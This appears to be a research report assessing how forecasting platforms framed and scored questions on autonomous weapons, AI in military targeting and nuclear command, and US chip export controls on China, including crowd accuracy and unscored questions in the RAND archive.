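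The Red Cross definition is broad enough to include guns that warships have carried for decades, which can detect and shoot at incoming missiles on their own. Foretell excluded these guns by asking about drones and human targets.

The answer depended on a statement by someone "with authority to speak on the matter". This meant the staff did not have to judge wreckage and leaked videos, but Foretell did not say who had that authority. A Pentagon spokesperson presumably did, but a drone manufacturer or a senator might not. The wording also did not make clear whether a Pentagon admission in 2022 of a strike in 2020 would have counted.

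The one precedent Foretell gave its forecasters shows why an official statement seemed necessary. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on attacks in Libya with the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone. According to Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021), the panel wrote that the drones had been programmed to attack without a data link to their operator. This doesn't establish whether any of them chose a target alone. The panel also left it unclear whether anyone died, and Foretell warned that the Kargu-2 might have been under manual control.

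This was a rolling question with a new window every quarter. A forecast made on 15 November 2021 covered the whole of 2022, while one made in January 2022 covered April 2022 to March 2023. This let Foretell keep one question open indefinitely with a horizon of 12 to 15 months. However, if the Pentagon had acknowledged a strike in December 2021, the acknowledgement would not have counted for forecasts made in November. The windows also overlapped, so a single acknowledgement could have settled several at once.

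The experts in the study gave an average forecast of 10 percent, with the optimists at 7 and the pessimists at 16. By 4 November the crowd forecast was about 17 percent, based on 184 forecasts. Page reported that several forecasters thought Russia or China might use such a weapon first and prompt the United States to respond in kind. That seems a weak reason for a forecast as high as 17 percent, because a rival would have had to use the weapon, the United States would have had to respond, and the Pentagon would have had to admit it, all before the end of 2022.

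CSET used the question as a metric for distrust of the military, because many of the experts had said that such a strike would increase distrust. Asking about acknowledgement suited that purpose, since people cannot lose trust over a strike they never hear about. But it made the forecast a poor guide to what the military might do, because the chance of an acknowledged strike is the chance of a strike multiplied by the chance that the military would admit to it. A forecast of 17 percent could mean a 20 percent chance of a strike and an 85 percent chance of an admission, or 50 percent and 34 percent.

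The question closed on 29 January 2022, and an administrator voided it. The answer for 2022 would almost certainly have been "no". More than four years later, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), a Ukrainian test would, if confirmed, be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. If the question had resolved "no", the experts' Brier score would have been 0.01 and the crowd's 0.03.

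For this question, the RAND Forecasting Initiative lists a final crowd forecast of 0 percent for "yes" on its scoring pages for the months to 24 September and 24 December 2021. Page's figure of about 17 percent falls between those dates, so the zeros are probably an artefact of the site and not the crowd's view. Scoring them as forecasts would make the crowd look perfectly accurate, even though the question never resolved.

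### Capability, deployment, use and acknowledgement

A question about military AI can concern capability (whether a weapon can do something), deployment (whether armed forces have it in service), use (whether they have used it that way) or acknowledgement (whether they admit it). The answers can differ for the same weapon.

In June 2026, the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a 2024 test in which Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front in a fully autonomous mode. Tom's Hardware reports that piloted drones later inspected the area, and that the victims were judged to include "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, so the evidence is limited to a drone maker's account and the later inspection. The government's official position is that it has no weapons in service that choose and attack targets without human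 involvement.

The table shows how four questions about Ukraine, each with a deadline at the end of 2024, would have been answered in January 2025 and how they would be answered now if Kokhanovskyy's account is true.

| Question | January 2025 | If the account is true |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: could a Ukrainian drone find and kill a person by itself? | Unclear | Yes |
| Deployment: did Ukraine have such drones in regular service? | Officially no | Still unclear, since this was a test |
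| Use: had Ukraine killed anyone with one? | No public evidence | Yes |
| Acknowledgement: had the government admitted it? | No | No |

Metaculus had a question with a similar deadline, *Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025?*, on which 124 forecasters put the chance at 38 percent. The question resolved "no" in January 2025, according to *What happens when war gets automated?* by Founders Pledge, a charity that had cited the forecast in its own research. The public first heard of the Ukrainian test 17 months later. Killing soldiers at the front may not count as assassination, so the test does not show that Metaculus was wrong. But a question about any killing by an autonomous weapon would probably have resolved "no" on the same date, and the most sceptical forecasters would have received the best scores for a wrong answer.

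Greater autonomy can make this problem worse. According to Small Wars Journal, a drone without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, the records that would show who or what chose the target.

A Russian attack in July 2026 shows that autonomy is a matter of degree. A drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that operators sent the drone to a particular station and that its AI, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, picked the target in the last stretch of the flight. Kramer (2026), who wrote the original report, says the drone hit a wall on the way. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

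Whether that is right depends on what counts as the target. A person chose the station, but the software selected what to hit there. An identical American strike would probably not have counted under Foretell's question, even if the Pentagon had admitted it, because the software was searching for tanks, not people.

Questions about deployment can be hard to resolve. In 2025 Metaculus asked when a member of the G-20 would first field lethal AI weapons that work with no human in the loop, and the median answer from 17 forecasters was May 2031. They gave a 25 percent chance that it would happen before late April 2029 and the same chance that it would not happen until after July 2037. Ukraine's test could not settle the question because Ukraine is not in the G-20. Russia is a member, but one experimental drone is arguably not a fielded weapon.

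Forecasts on a related question are hard to reconcile with these dates. In October 2025, 59 Metaculus forecasters gave an 80 percent chance that "slaughterbots" would kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035, a figure shown alongside Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021). Both groups of forecasters could be right if terrorists build such weapons before any G-20 army formally adopts them. It seems more likely that they defined "autonomous" differently.

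### Why Replicator would be hard to score

The Pentagon's Replicator programme seems a good subject for a deployment question because it had a numerical target and a deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) describes the aim, announced in August 2023, as fielding thousands of "attritable" uncrewed systems by August 2025. Attritable systems are cheap enough that the military can accept losing more of them.

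A platform could have asked whether the Pentagon would field at least 2,000 of these systems by the deadline, but the answer would have been hard to establish. Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler (2025), in *Is Replicator Replicable?*, found no full public list of types and quantities. The Defense Innovation Unit, which ran the programme, reported that it was on track. The only public update they found on the deadline was one official's statement about "hundreds" of Switchblades, small drones that fly into their targets. The Washington Times (2025) concluded that the Pentagon had apparently fielded only hundreds of systems by August 2025.

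On that evidence the answer would be "no", but the programme's former director disagreed. *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) described the goal as procuring thousands of drones, not fielding them. Some official usage counts a drone on order as procured, but a soldier can't use it until it arrives with training and spare parts. The answer could therefore depend on whether the question says "procured" or "fielded".

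It would also be hard to say whether the Replicator programme survived. The Pentagon handed it to a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to Responsible Statecraft. Hicks and Sherman (2026) argue in *Move Fast and Scale* that its core intent, approach and funding have continued under other names, but Hicks launched Replicator as deputy secretary of defense, so she is judging her own work. Even a clear "yes" on the number of drones would reveal little about autonomous killing, since a person chooses the Switchblade's target.

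Questions about public declarations are much easier to settle, because nobody has to inspect a weapon. Anthony (2018), in *Of the top 10 AI companies, how many will pledge not to*, asked Metaculus users how many leading companies would promise not to develop lethal autonomous weapons. The 96 forecasters expected about six, but only two did. In Metaculus' *Will the AI's major professional society take a position on "killer robots"?*, 15 forecasters put the chance at 17 percent, and the answer was "no". But a declaration is weak evidence about weapons. Google, for example, dropped its pledge in 2025.

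### The Iran war

These questions are hardest when AI plays a large role but a person still makes the final decision. In the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, the Maven targeting system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

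According to Small Wars Journal, the US military currently uses AI to help detect, identify and prioritise targets, while a person makes the final decision to attack. If the military worked this way in Iran, Foretell's question would have resolved "no" for the whole war. A crowd forecast of 2 percent would have scored very well, but an official who took it to mean that AI would play a minor part in the next war would have been badly wrong.

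A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people were presumably working at once, so we can't infer from this figure how long anyone spent on each decision. Review time matters because an officer with 20 minutes and fresh imagery can reject a bad target, while one with 20 seconds can do little more than approve what the software proposes, even though both count as a human decision. A question about the median review time, or about the share of targets software proposed, would be closer to what policymakers want to know, but only the Pentagon could supply the answer.

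UN talks on autonomous weapons have a similar gap. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, they have focused on systems that select and engage targets without further human intervention. Some participants want the talks to cover software that advises on targeting too. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and Small Wars Journal considers the word "appropriate" ambiguous. A forecasting question that relies on the military's own description of a strike would have the same ambiguity.

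Platforms could partly solve this problem by asking about a document that somebody is likely to publish. For example, they could ask whether an official US investigation will find that AI-generated target information contributed to civilian deaths. Resolving the question would still depend on the Pentagon's willingness to publish, but the answer would at least concern AI's part in the strike.

### Neural networks in nuclear command

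The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, faced similar problems when it worked with Metaculus on nuclear weapons. Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) started from worst-case scenarios and worked back to the trends that would have to combine to produce them, in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*. Metaculus then put the resulting questions to its pro forecasters, whom it describes as the top 2 percent on the platform. The institute announced the results on 21 September 2022 in *IST to Partner with Metaculus on Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*.

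| Question | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| US puts a neural network into nuclear command systems by 2028, publicly known by 2038 | 20% |
| China does the same | 15% |
| US fields an armed uncrewed naval vehicle | September 2025 |
| China does the same | May 2026 |
| China's share of high-impact AI papers in 2027 | 30% |
| Chinese military action in foreign or contested territory kills at least five before 2028 | 27% |
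| Air or sea incident between US and Chinese forces causes military casualties before 2028 | 19% |
| China conducts a nuclear test by 2028 | 8% |
| China abandons its policy of "no first use" of nuclear weapons by 2028 | 5% |

For the first two questions, a neural network counted if it was an essential component in selecting targets or planning a missile's path, or even if it only removed noise from a signal. The forecasters thought noise removal and path planning were among the more likely uses, perhaps alongside older systems that would check the results. The 20 percent therefore includes uses that would not give AI control of American nuclear weapons.

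The forecasters thought China was more likely to adopt neural networks first, because its government had made AI a priority and it had fewer old systems to replace. The table does not show this either, because the question also required the adoption to become publicly known. One forecaster gave the United States a 60 percent chance of adoption and a 35 percent chance that this would become known, which multiply to 21 percent. For China, the same forecaster gave 70 percent and 15 percent, or about 10.5 percent. Someone who saw only the final numbers would think this forecaster considered the United States twice as likely to adopt the technology.

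Some forecasters suspected that both countries had already fielded armed uncrewed naval vehicles without any public report, so the median dates partly reflect when forecasters expected the news to come out. The forecasters also generally believed the true chance of a Chinese nuclear test was above 8 percent, but that the public probably wouldn't learn of one.

Even past events were hard to classify. To estimate the chance of Chinese military action, the forecasters looked at how often similar clashes had happened. They debated at length whether to count the 2020 fighting in the Galwan Valley, which killed 20 Indian soldiers, because public information did not establish whether Chinese troops had crossed the line of control.

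Allowing ten more years for evidence to emerge was a sensible way to deal with secrecy. With a similar two-year rule, a question about 2024 could have taken the Ukrainian report into account, though the staff would still have had to decide whether to believe it. The drawback of the ten-year rule is that a "no" on neural networks will not be final until 2038. The other yes/no questions cannot resolve "no" before 2028, so it is too early to judge the group's accuracy from these forecasts.

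A related Metaculus question, *By 2024, will the next Nuclear Posture Review explicitly affirm that decisions* (2021), asked whether this official statement of US nuclear policy would say that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The 41 forecasters gave this a 78 percent chance, and the question resolved "yes" on 27 October 2022, for a Brier score of about 0.05.

The institute's larger aim was to estimate the prospects of confidence-building measures, diplomatic steps that reduce uncertainty between rival states, but Wehsener and colleagues gave no probability for any of them. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi publicly agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Founders Pledge, which had earlier funded US-China dialogues on AI, reports that the principle entered US law a few weeks later. The agreement was the kind of measure the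 project had hoped to assess, and it came within the five years that most of the project's questions covered.

The agreement would not prevent the neural network questions from resolving "yes". A president could keep sole authority over a launch while neural networks filter the warning signals and rank the targets. As with Maven in Iran, a person would make the decision using information shaped by software.

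## Questions on chip export controls

It takes advanced chips to train and run software that ranks targets or filters warning signals. American companies design the best of these chips, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022. CSET describes two kinds of restrictions. List-based controls cover particular technologies, such as fast AI chips and the machines that make them, and exporters need a licence to send these to anyone in China. End-use and end-user controls cover particular purposes, such as military ones, and particular customers, many of them on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" blurs the line between commercial and military use. A chip in a commercial data centre may therefore be used for military work.

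### Four futures for the chip trade

Foretell began asking about the chip trade in late 2020, two years before the main controls. CSET described four possible futures, which depended on whether China could still buy foreign chips and whether it could still buy foreign equipment to make its own.

| | Equipment still available | Equipment cut off |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips still available** | I: China imports chips while building its own industry | II: China stays dependent on imported chips |
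| **Chips cut off** | III: China makes more of its own chips, many of them older types | IV: China loses access to advanced chips |

If the United States and its allies withhold only chipmaking equipment (Scenario II), China keeps buying their chips, and they can still threaten to cut off that supply later. Withholding only chips (Scenario III) leads China to spend more on foreign equipment for its own factories, which weakens the threat. CSET expected Scenario IV to harm China's economic, technological and military development, but also to do lasting damage to American and allied companies.

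CSET proposed seven metrics to track China's access. Two were changes in export policy and five were amounts of trade or revenue. The table shows results for four of the amounts. Each question had five possible ranges, so a forecast that gives every range equal odds again has a Brier score of 0.80.

| Metric | Correct range | Crowd's final forecast for it | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment, 2021 | $40–50 billion | 13% | 1.05 |
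| Top five equipment makers' share of revenue from China, 2021 | 25–30% | 44% | 0.43 |
| Chinese chip imports, 2022 | Over $410 billion | 36% | 0.61 |
| US chip exports to China, 2022 | $8.5–10 billion | 71% | 0.12 |

The crowd did worst on equipment imports, giving an 82 percent chance that they would total $40 billion or less (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *What will be the value, in dollars, of all Chinese imports*, 2020). It did better on the equipment makers' revenue (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *What percentage of the combined revenue of the top five semiconductor manufacturing*, 2020).

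The questions about 2022 should have been easier because they stayed open until 1 January 2023, when forecasters could see most of the year's trade data. That may explain the good result on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of U.S. exports* (2021). But the crowd still slightly preferred the range below the correct one for total chip imports (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *What will be the value, in dollars, of all Chinese imports*, 2021). Foretell voided the remaining question, on American equipment exports in the first half of 2021, because of a data error and reissued it for 2022 (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *What will be the value, in dollars, of U.S. exports*, 2020).

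Even perfect forecasts of these amounts would not have shown whether China was losing access to the chips that matter for AI. The customs code behind the chip figures covers every kind of integrated circuit, including those in cars and washing machines. China imported more than $410 billion of chips in 2022, although the United States cut it off from the most advanced ones that October. Controls can even increase equipment imports, if Chinese chipmakers stock up because they expect to lose access. By the end of 2022 American policy had moved to Scenario IV, but an analyst who looked only at the import totals might have chosen Scenario I.

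### Five chipmakers and a one-year window

One of Foretell's policy metrics was how many of five leading Chinese chipmakers, including the memory-chip maker YMTC, would face new American controls in 2021. The list left out SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which had recently become subject to controls. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many of the top chipmakers in China will be subject to* (2020) counted a company if the US government added it to the Entity List or if the press reported that the Commerce Department had told the chip industry to treat it as a military end user.

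The 88 forecasters gave a 64 percent chance to zero companies, 21 percent to one and 15 percent to two or more. The answer was zero, so the forecast had a Brier score of 0.20. Equal odds on the three answers would have scored 0.67.

In December 2022, less than a year after the window closed, the United States put YMTC on the Entity List. This doesn't make the forecast wrong. The crowd had given a 36 percent chance that at least one of the five would face controls within a year. If the risk had stayed the same in 2022, the chance of controls by the end of that year would have been 59 percent (1 − 0.64 × 0.64). The one-year forecast could easily have led an official planning several years ahead to think controls were unlikely. Foretell could have avoided this by asking about two or three windows of different lengths at once.

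The question could also miss countrywide controls, because it counted only measures against particular companies. The October 2022 controls restricted equipment for advanced chip production throughout China, regardless of who owned the factory. If the United States had introduced them in 2021, they would have hurt several of the five chipmakers, but the answer could still have been zero.

### The Dutch letter

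The United States could not cut off China's supply of chipmaking equipment alone, because Japanese and Dutch companies also make the most important machines. On 19 January 2023, INFER asked whether Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea or any other country would announce by 31 March that it was joining the American chip ban. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any of the following countries announce on or before 31 March* (2023), a "yes" required an official announcement from the country concerned, but a promise to follow only some of the American measures would count.

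On 6 March, INFER published the crowd's forecasts in a blog post, *Will U.S. allies go along with new export controls on China?* (Frick, 2023). The crowd thought Japan and the Netherlands would both probably make an announcement, but by the time the question closed, it no longer thought so about the Netherlands.

| Country | 6 March | Final forecast | Outcome | Squared difference, final forecast |
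|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 57% | 51% | Yes | 0.240 |
| Netherlands | 58% | 12% | Yes | 0.774 |
| South Korea | 25% | 12% | No | 0.014 |
| Any other country | 16% | 8% | No | 0.006 |

Two days after the blog post, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament in a letter that the Netherlands would restrict exports of advanced chipmaking equipment. This announcement presumably settled the question, yet the forecast for the Netherlands fell by 46 points.

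Forecasters were probably reacting to the letter itself. The approaching deadline can't explain a fall of that size, since Japan had started almost level with the Netherlands and lost only six points. The South China Morning Post reported that the letter was not expected to name China or give technical details. Export Compliance Daily's *Netherlands Previews New Chip Export Controls; Expects to Publish Before Summer* (2023) described the controls as still "being prepared". Anyone who believed that only a finished rule would count therefore had good reason to expect the Dutch to miss the deadline. The Dutch government published the order on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 September, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023).

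INFER's question required only an announcement, not a finished rule, and partial adoption was enough. The Internet Governance Project's *New Dutch semiconductor export controls, a global regime grows* (2023) described the planned measures as consistent with the American controls of October 2022. According to an article from CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, the letter followed the main points of the American strategy almost word for word, including the aim of keeping Dutch goods out of military systems. The forecasters therefore seem to have understood what happened but misread the question's resolution criteria. Before the letter, one of them had pointed out that Japan and the Netherlands might need several months to implement restrictions, which was true but did not affect when they would announce them.

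INFER's staff left the question open for more than three weeks after the letter, and forecasters may instead have taken this as a sign that the letter did not count. INFER could have prevented this by issuing a clarification. The archive does not include the forecasters' reasons, so it's impossible to say which explanation is right.

INFER's wording also did not capture when Dutch policy changed. According to Agence Europe, the Netherlands had joined the American initiative in January, at the same time as Japan, without announcing it. Kevin Wolf, an export-control specialist at CSET, warned in INFER's blog post that governments could act informally, for example by quietly asking a few companies not to sell certain machines. Japan said in early March that it had not decided on the details, then announced controls on 23 types of equipment on the last day of the window.

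The squared differences in the table average 0.26 per option, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50 percent to everything would have scored. The Netherlands accounts for three quarters of the total. The forecasts of 6 March would have scored 0.11, so the crowd's error more than doubled in the final weeks. If the staff had decided that the Dutch letter did not count, the final forecasts would have scored 0.07. The platform's own scores cover the whole time a question is open, so the crowd's official result may have been better than 0.26.

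### Tightening and loosening in 2025

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration introduced the AI diffusion rule. It required licences for exports of advanced AI chips worldwide and, for the first time, controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some AI models. RAND then asked whether the United States would introduce new or wider controls on AI chips, cloud access to AI computing or model weights, with an effective date between 1 May and 31 December 2025.

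The crowd put the chance of new or expanded US export controls at 55 percent on 9 May, judging from a participant's forecast page on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site. That was reasonable, because the Trump administration was withdrawing the January rule that month and had promised a replacement, although its form and timing were unknown, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. No replacement came. The forecast fell to 10 percent by early December and 5 percent at the end, and the question resolved "no", according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls*.

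A single new control that met the criteria would have produced a "yes", however many others the government had relaxed, because RAND did not weigh tightening against loosening. The difficult part was that a control had to apply broadly and not target a single country or company.

This excluded much of what happened that year. In April the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier rules. That decision came before RAND's window opened and was aimed at China anyway. In July the government signalled that it might allow the sales after all, as part of a trade truce, according to Fortune (2025). In September it extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. That measure was broad but concerned ownership, not AI chips, and the government suspended it in November.

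Leaving out single-country controls is a strange choice for studying competition with China, since most of the controls that matter target China. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres. If the government had done this in 2025, RAND's question might still have resolved "no".

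Metaculus had asked a similar question without this restriction. In will_aldred (2024), *Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute*, 48 forecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the United States would limit Chinese developers' access to American cloud computing before 2025. The United States did not do so, but like the forecast on the five chipmakers, this one gives little information about the years after its deadline.

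### Nvidia's sales to China

A controlled chip can reach a Chinese customer only if the US government allows the sale, Nvidia ships the chip and the Chinese government lets it in. Forecasting questions have covered different steps in this process, so their answers can differ.

In July 2023 Good Judgment Open asked whether new American restrictions would require a licence for Nvidia's A800, another chip designed for the Chinese market, before 10 November. The question, *Before 10 November 2023, will the US impose new export restrictions* (2023), counted a restriction only from the effective date of a published rule. The government released such a rule on 17 October, but its effective date was about a week after the deadline, so the answer was "no". The crowd's final forecast of 10 percent earned an excellent Brier score of 0.01. In late October, however, the government had told Nvidia to apply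 the new requirement immediately. Forecasters who answered "yes" because they correctly expected Nvidia to lose its unlicensed sales by November got poor scores.

President Trump said after a 2025 summit with Xi Jinping that approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200, and in January 2026 the United States began to consider applications case by case, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. The chips had to pass through an American testing laboratory so the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

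Then China held up the sales. By 27 May, the United States had approved about ten Chinese buyers but no H200 had arrived, according to Octagon AI (2026), a site that analyses prediction markets. Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began only in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive announced that it was no longer shipping them but did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

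A forecaster who correctly predicted the American decision in January would therefore have been wrong to expect a steady supply of chips. China was the obstacle for seven months, and the American licensing policy was still in place when shipments stopped in November.

Kalshi wrote its contract about the H200 with this problem in mind. It pays out if at least one H200 physically reaches mainland China before 2027. Licences, orders, payments and deliveries to Hong Kong do not count. In late May the price implied a probability of 80 percent, and the August deliveries appear to meet the condition. The rule is clear, but one chip satisfies it, so the forecast doesn't indicate how much computing power China gained. James reports that each of the two companies could buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

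Metaculus' *Will any NVIDIA GPUs better than the H200 be allowed* attracted about 1,800 forecasters. The answer was "no", as the United States did not allow anything better than the H200 to go to China before 14 March 2026. In another Metaculus question, *Will a Chinese firm make a large order* (2024), 29 forecasters estimated the chance of a large Chinese order of American or allied AI chips before 2027. They were very unsure, with a median of 50 percent and the middle half of their forecasts running from 22 to 75 percent, and the answer turned out to be "yes".

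In May 2026, Polymarket traders gave about a 10 percent chance that Trump would announce relief from AI export restrictions for China. Orrery's *Will Trump announce AI export restrictions relief for China?* reported only about $16,000 of orders on the market, too little for a reliable price.

### Could China build the machines itself?

RAND came closer to asking whether the controls work. Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow at RAND, was studying the controls' effects and wanted to know whether China could replace the lithography machines they block it from buying, according to an interview with the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines can make chips down to the 7-nanometre generation, which TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, reached in 2018. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines make more advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them.

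In October 2024 RAND posted two questions about Chinese lithography machines, one on deep ultraviolet (DUV) and one on extreme ultraviolet (EUV). The crowd gave a 37 percent chance that a Chinese organisation would produce a DUV machine capable of processing at least 140 wafers an hour before 2026 (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines*, 2024). It gave a 45 percent chance to an EUV machine capable of 90 wafers an hour before 2030 (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines*, 2024). Both thresholds were roughly half the speed of ASML's latest models, and research machines and prototypes did not count. RAND closed the questions after about six weeks and did not score them.

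The answer to the DUV question was almost certainly "no". The risk-intelligence company RANE (2026) cites a July report that Chinese manufacturers had begun producing immersion DUV machines and planned to ship about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. If the answer was "no", the crowd's Brier score would have been 0.14. The crowd rightly considered "no" more likely, but it gave too high a chance to something that would have had to happen within 14 months.

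The EUV forecast also looks high. In June 2026, AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* used ASML's history to estimate how long China might need. Commercial development of EUV began in 1997, and TSMC first used it to make 5-nanometre chips 23 years later, in 2020. At that pace, China would reach the same point in 2038 if it began in 2015, or in 2044 if its serious effort began in 2021. Matching China's current prototype to ASML's early machines gives 2037 to 2039. The same two methods suggest 2032 to 2038 for large-scale production of 7-nanometre chips on Chinese DUV machines.

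These dates are for mass production of chips, while RAND's question required only a sufficiently fast machine. ASML shipped its first high-volume EUV machine in 2017, three years before TSMC's 5-nanometre chips, so RAND's milestone should come about three years sooner. That is still the mid-2030s at the earliest, well after the 2030 deadline.

One company's history is weak evidence for a forecast, as the AI Futures Project recognises. Chinese engineers know which approaches worked for ASML, and some of them used to work there. They have generous state funding, and increasingly capable AI may speed up their research. But their suppliers have much less experience than ASML's, and Chinese chipmakers have been reluctant to test domestic machines. For a 45 percent chance by 2030 to be right, the advantages would have to save China at least five years.

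The AI Futures Project also criticises the wording of existing questions. Metaculus asked when China would have a "fully functional" EUV machine, a condition that a single prototype might meet many years before mass production. RAND's question excluded prototypes and required a minimum speed, but a machine's speed doesn't show how fine its patterns are or how many of the chips work. A DUV machine that could make only 28-nanometre chips would have counted if it was fast enough. One RAND Forecasting Initiative participant questioned why RAND had chosen that technique, since China might skip it and copy ASML's newest machines.

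RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* later compared the crowd with a Delphi panel, a group of experts who give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. The experts were slightly more accurate, according to a 2026 summary by ThinkTankWeekly. Only the DUV deadline had passed by then, so the comparison is based on a single outcome.

### Forecasting a policy and forecasting its effect

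The questions on chipmakers, allies and the 2025 controls concerned policy, while those on trade figures, H200 deliveries and lithography machines concerned its possible commercial and industrial effects. None covered the controls' effect on Chinese military AI, though limiting it is the main reason for the controls. CSET's scenarios included military consequences, but all seven of its metrics measured China's access to chips and equipment.

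Experts disagree about the effect of chip export controls. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has long argued that they encourage China to develop its own chips, and Peter Wennink, ASML's chief executive when the Dutch controls were announced, argued the same about chipmaking. James reports that Chinese chips had already taken over much of the home market by the time the H200 arrived, which gives this view some support. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations instead expects Nvidia's chips to give Chinese industry a powerful boost. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* also notes doubts about whether the controls will work in the long term. Two officials could therefore accept the same forecast of tighter controls, but one would expect a weaker Chinese military and the other a more self-sufficient one. In Page's terms this is a factor disagreement, which a forecast of the policy can't settle.

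A direct question about the military effect would be very hard to resolve. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that buyers can redirect chips after import and hide behind shell companies, and that American officials have little power to check on chips once they are in China. A platform could count public Chinese military tenders that mention Nvidia chips, but the count would also fall if the armed forces stopped publishing tenders or bought through intermediaries.

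Questions about China's civilian AI are more practical. Metaculus has asked whether a Chinese company will have trained a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) mainly on Chinese chips before 2027, provided that any Chinese company has trained one by then. One published forecast was 71 percent. A "yes" would be evidence that China can do some of its most demanding work without American chips. It would not show how much more the company could have done with American chips, or whether the Chinese military uses the model.

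## How accurate the crowds have been

People who call a crowd forecast accurate may mean that the crowd beats chance, for example by scoring better than someone who answers 50 percent to every question. They may instead mean that it beats a projection of past data, beats experts on the subject, or is well calibrated, so that events it gives a 20 percent chance happen about a fifth of the time.

A crowd can pass one of these tests and fail another. If it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which days will be wet. A crowd can also beat chance easily and still be less accurate than a forecast that simply extends last year's trend.

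Testing calibration takes a lot of data. If a crowd correctly gives each of ten independent events a 20 percent chance, there is still an 11 percent chance that none of them happens (0.8 to the tenth power). Even with a hundred such events, the number that happen would usually still fall anywhere from 12 to 28.

Researchers have tried all four tests on questions about AI or security, but some tests had far more data than others. Metaculus has compared its AI forecasts with chance and examined their calibration. In CSET's test on 16 metrics, Foretell's crowd did better than trend projections. The comparisons with experts rest on only a few outcomes from Page's study and one from RAND's work on Chinese lithography. The evidence from the ACE tournament is stronger. *Crowd Prediction Systems* reports that elite forecasters in the tournament were more accurate than intelligence analysts with access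 to classified information. But those were the best 2 percent of forecasters, working in teams on general geopolitical questions. Foretell, INFER and the RAND initiative seem to have no published calibration tests.

### The RAND archive and its missing questions

The archive of the RAND Forecasting Initiative covers all three programmes. Over seven seasons, 3,433 forecasters submitted 200,901 forecasts and wrote 183,752 rationales. The platform published 409 questions and scored 298 of them.

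The 3,433 forecasts average about 490 per question, but many were updates by the same people, so the crowd on a typical question was much smaller than the total suggests. On the question about US chip exports to China in 2022, for example, 72 people made 606 forecasts, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

The platform never scored the other 111 questions, or 27 percent of the total. The archive preserves only the scored ones, so identifying the rest means checking older copies of the site. Some were probably voided, like the questions on Pentagon AI spending in 2021 and the lethal drone. RAND closed its two lithography questions without scoring them, and the question about a Chinese base in Africa still had almost a year to run in January 2026, a few months before the platform shut.

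Other questions may have been forgotten. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be an organized employee protest* was still "awaiting resolution by an admin" in an old copy, which lists a start date of June 2022 and a closing date of September 2021. This was one period of a rolling question, and the archive does not show whether its totals count each period separately, so some of the 111 may be duplicates of questions that the platform did score.

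Leaving these questions out could bias the record in either direction. Long-range questions are usually harder, so omitting them makes the crowd look better. Voiding a question about grants has the same effect, because the crowd's previous forecast on the subject was more than double the recorded figure. But the crowd would have scored well on some omitted questions about rare events that did not happen, such as an acknowledged drone killing.

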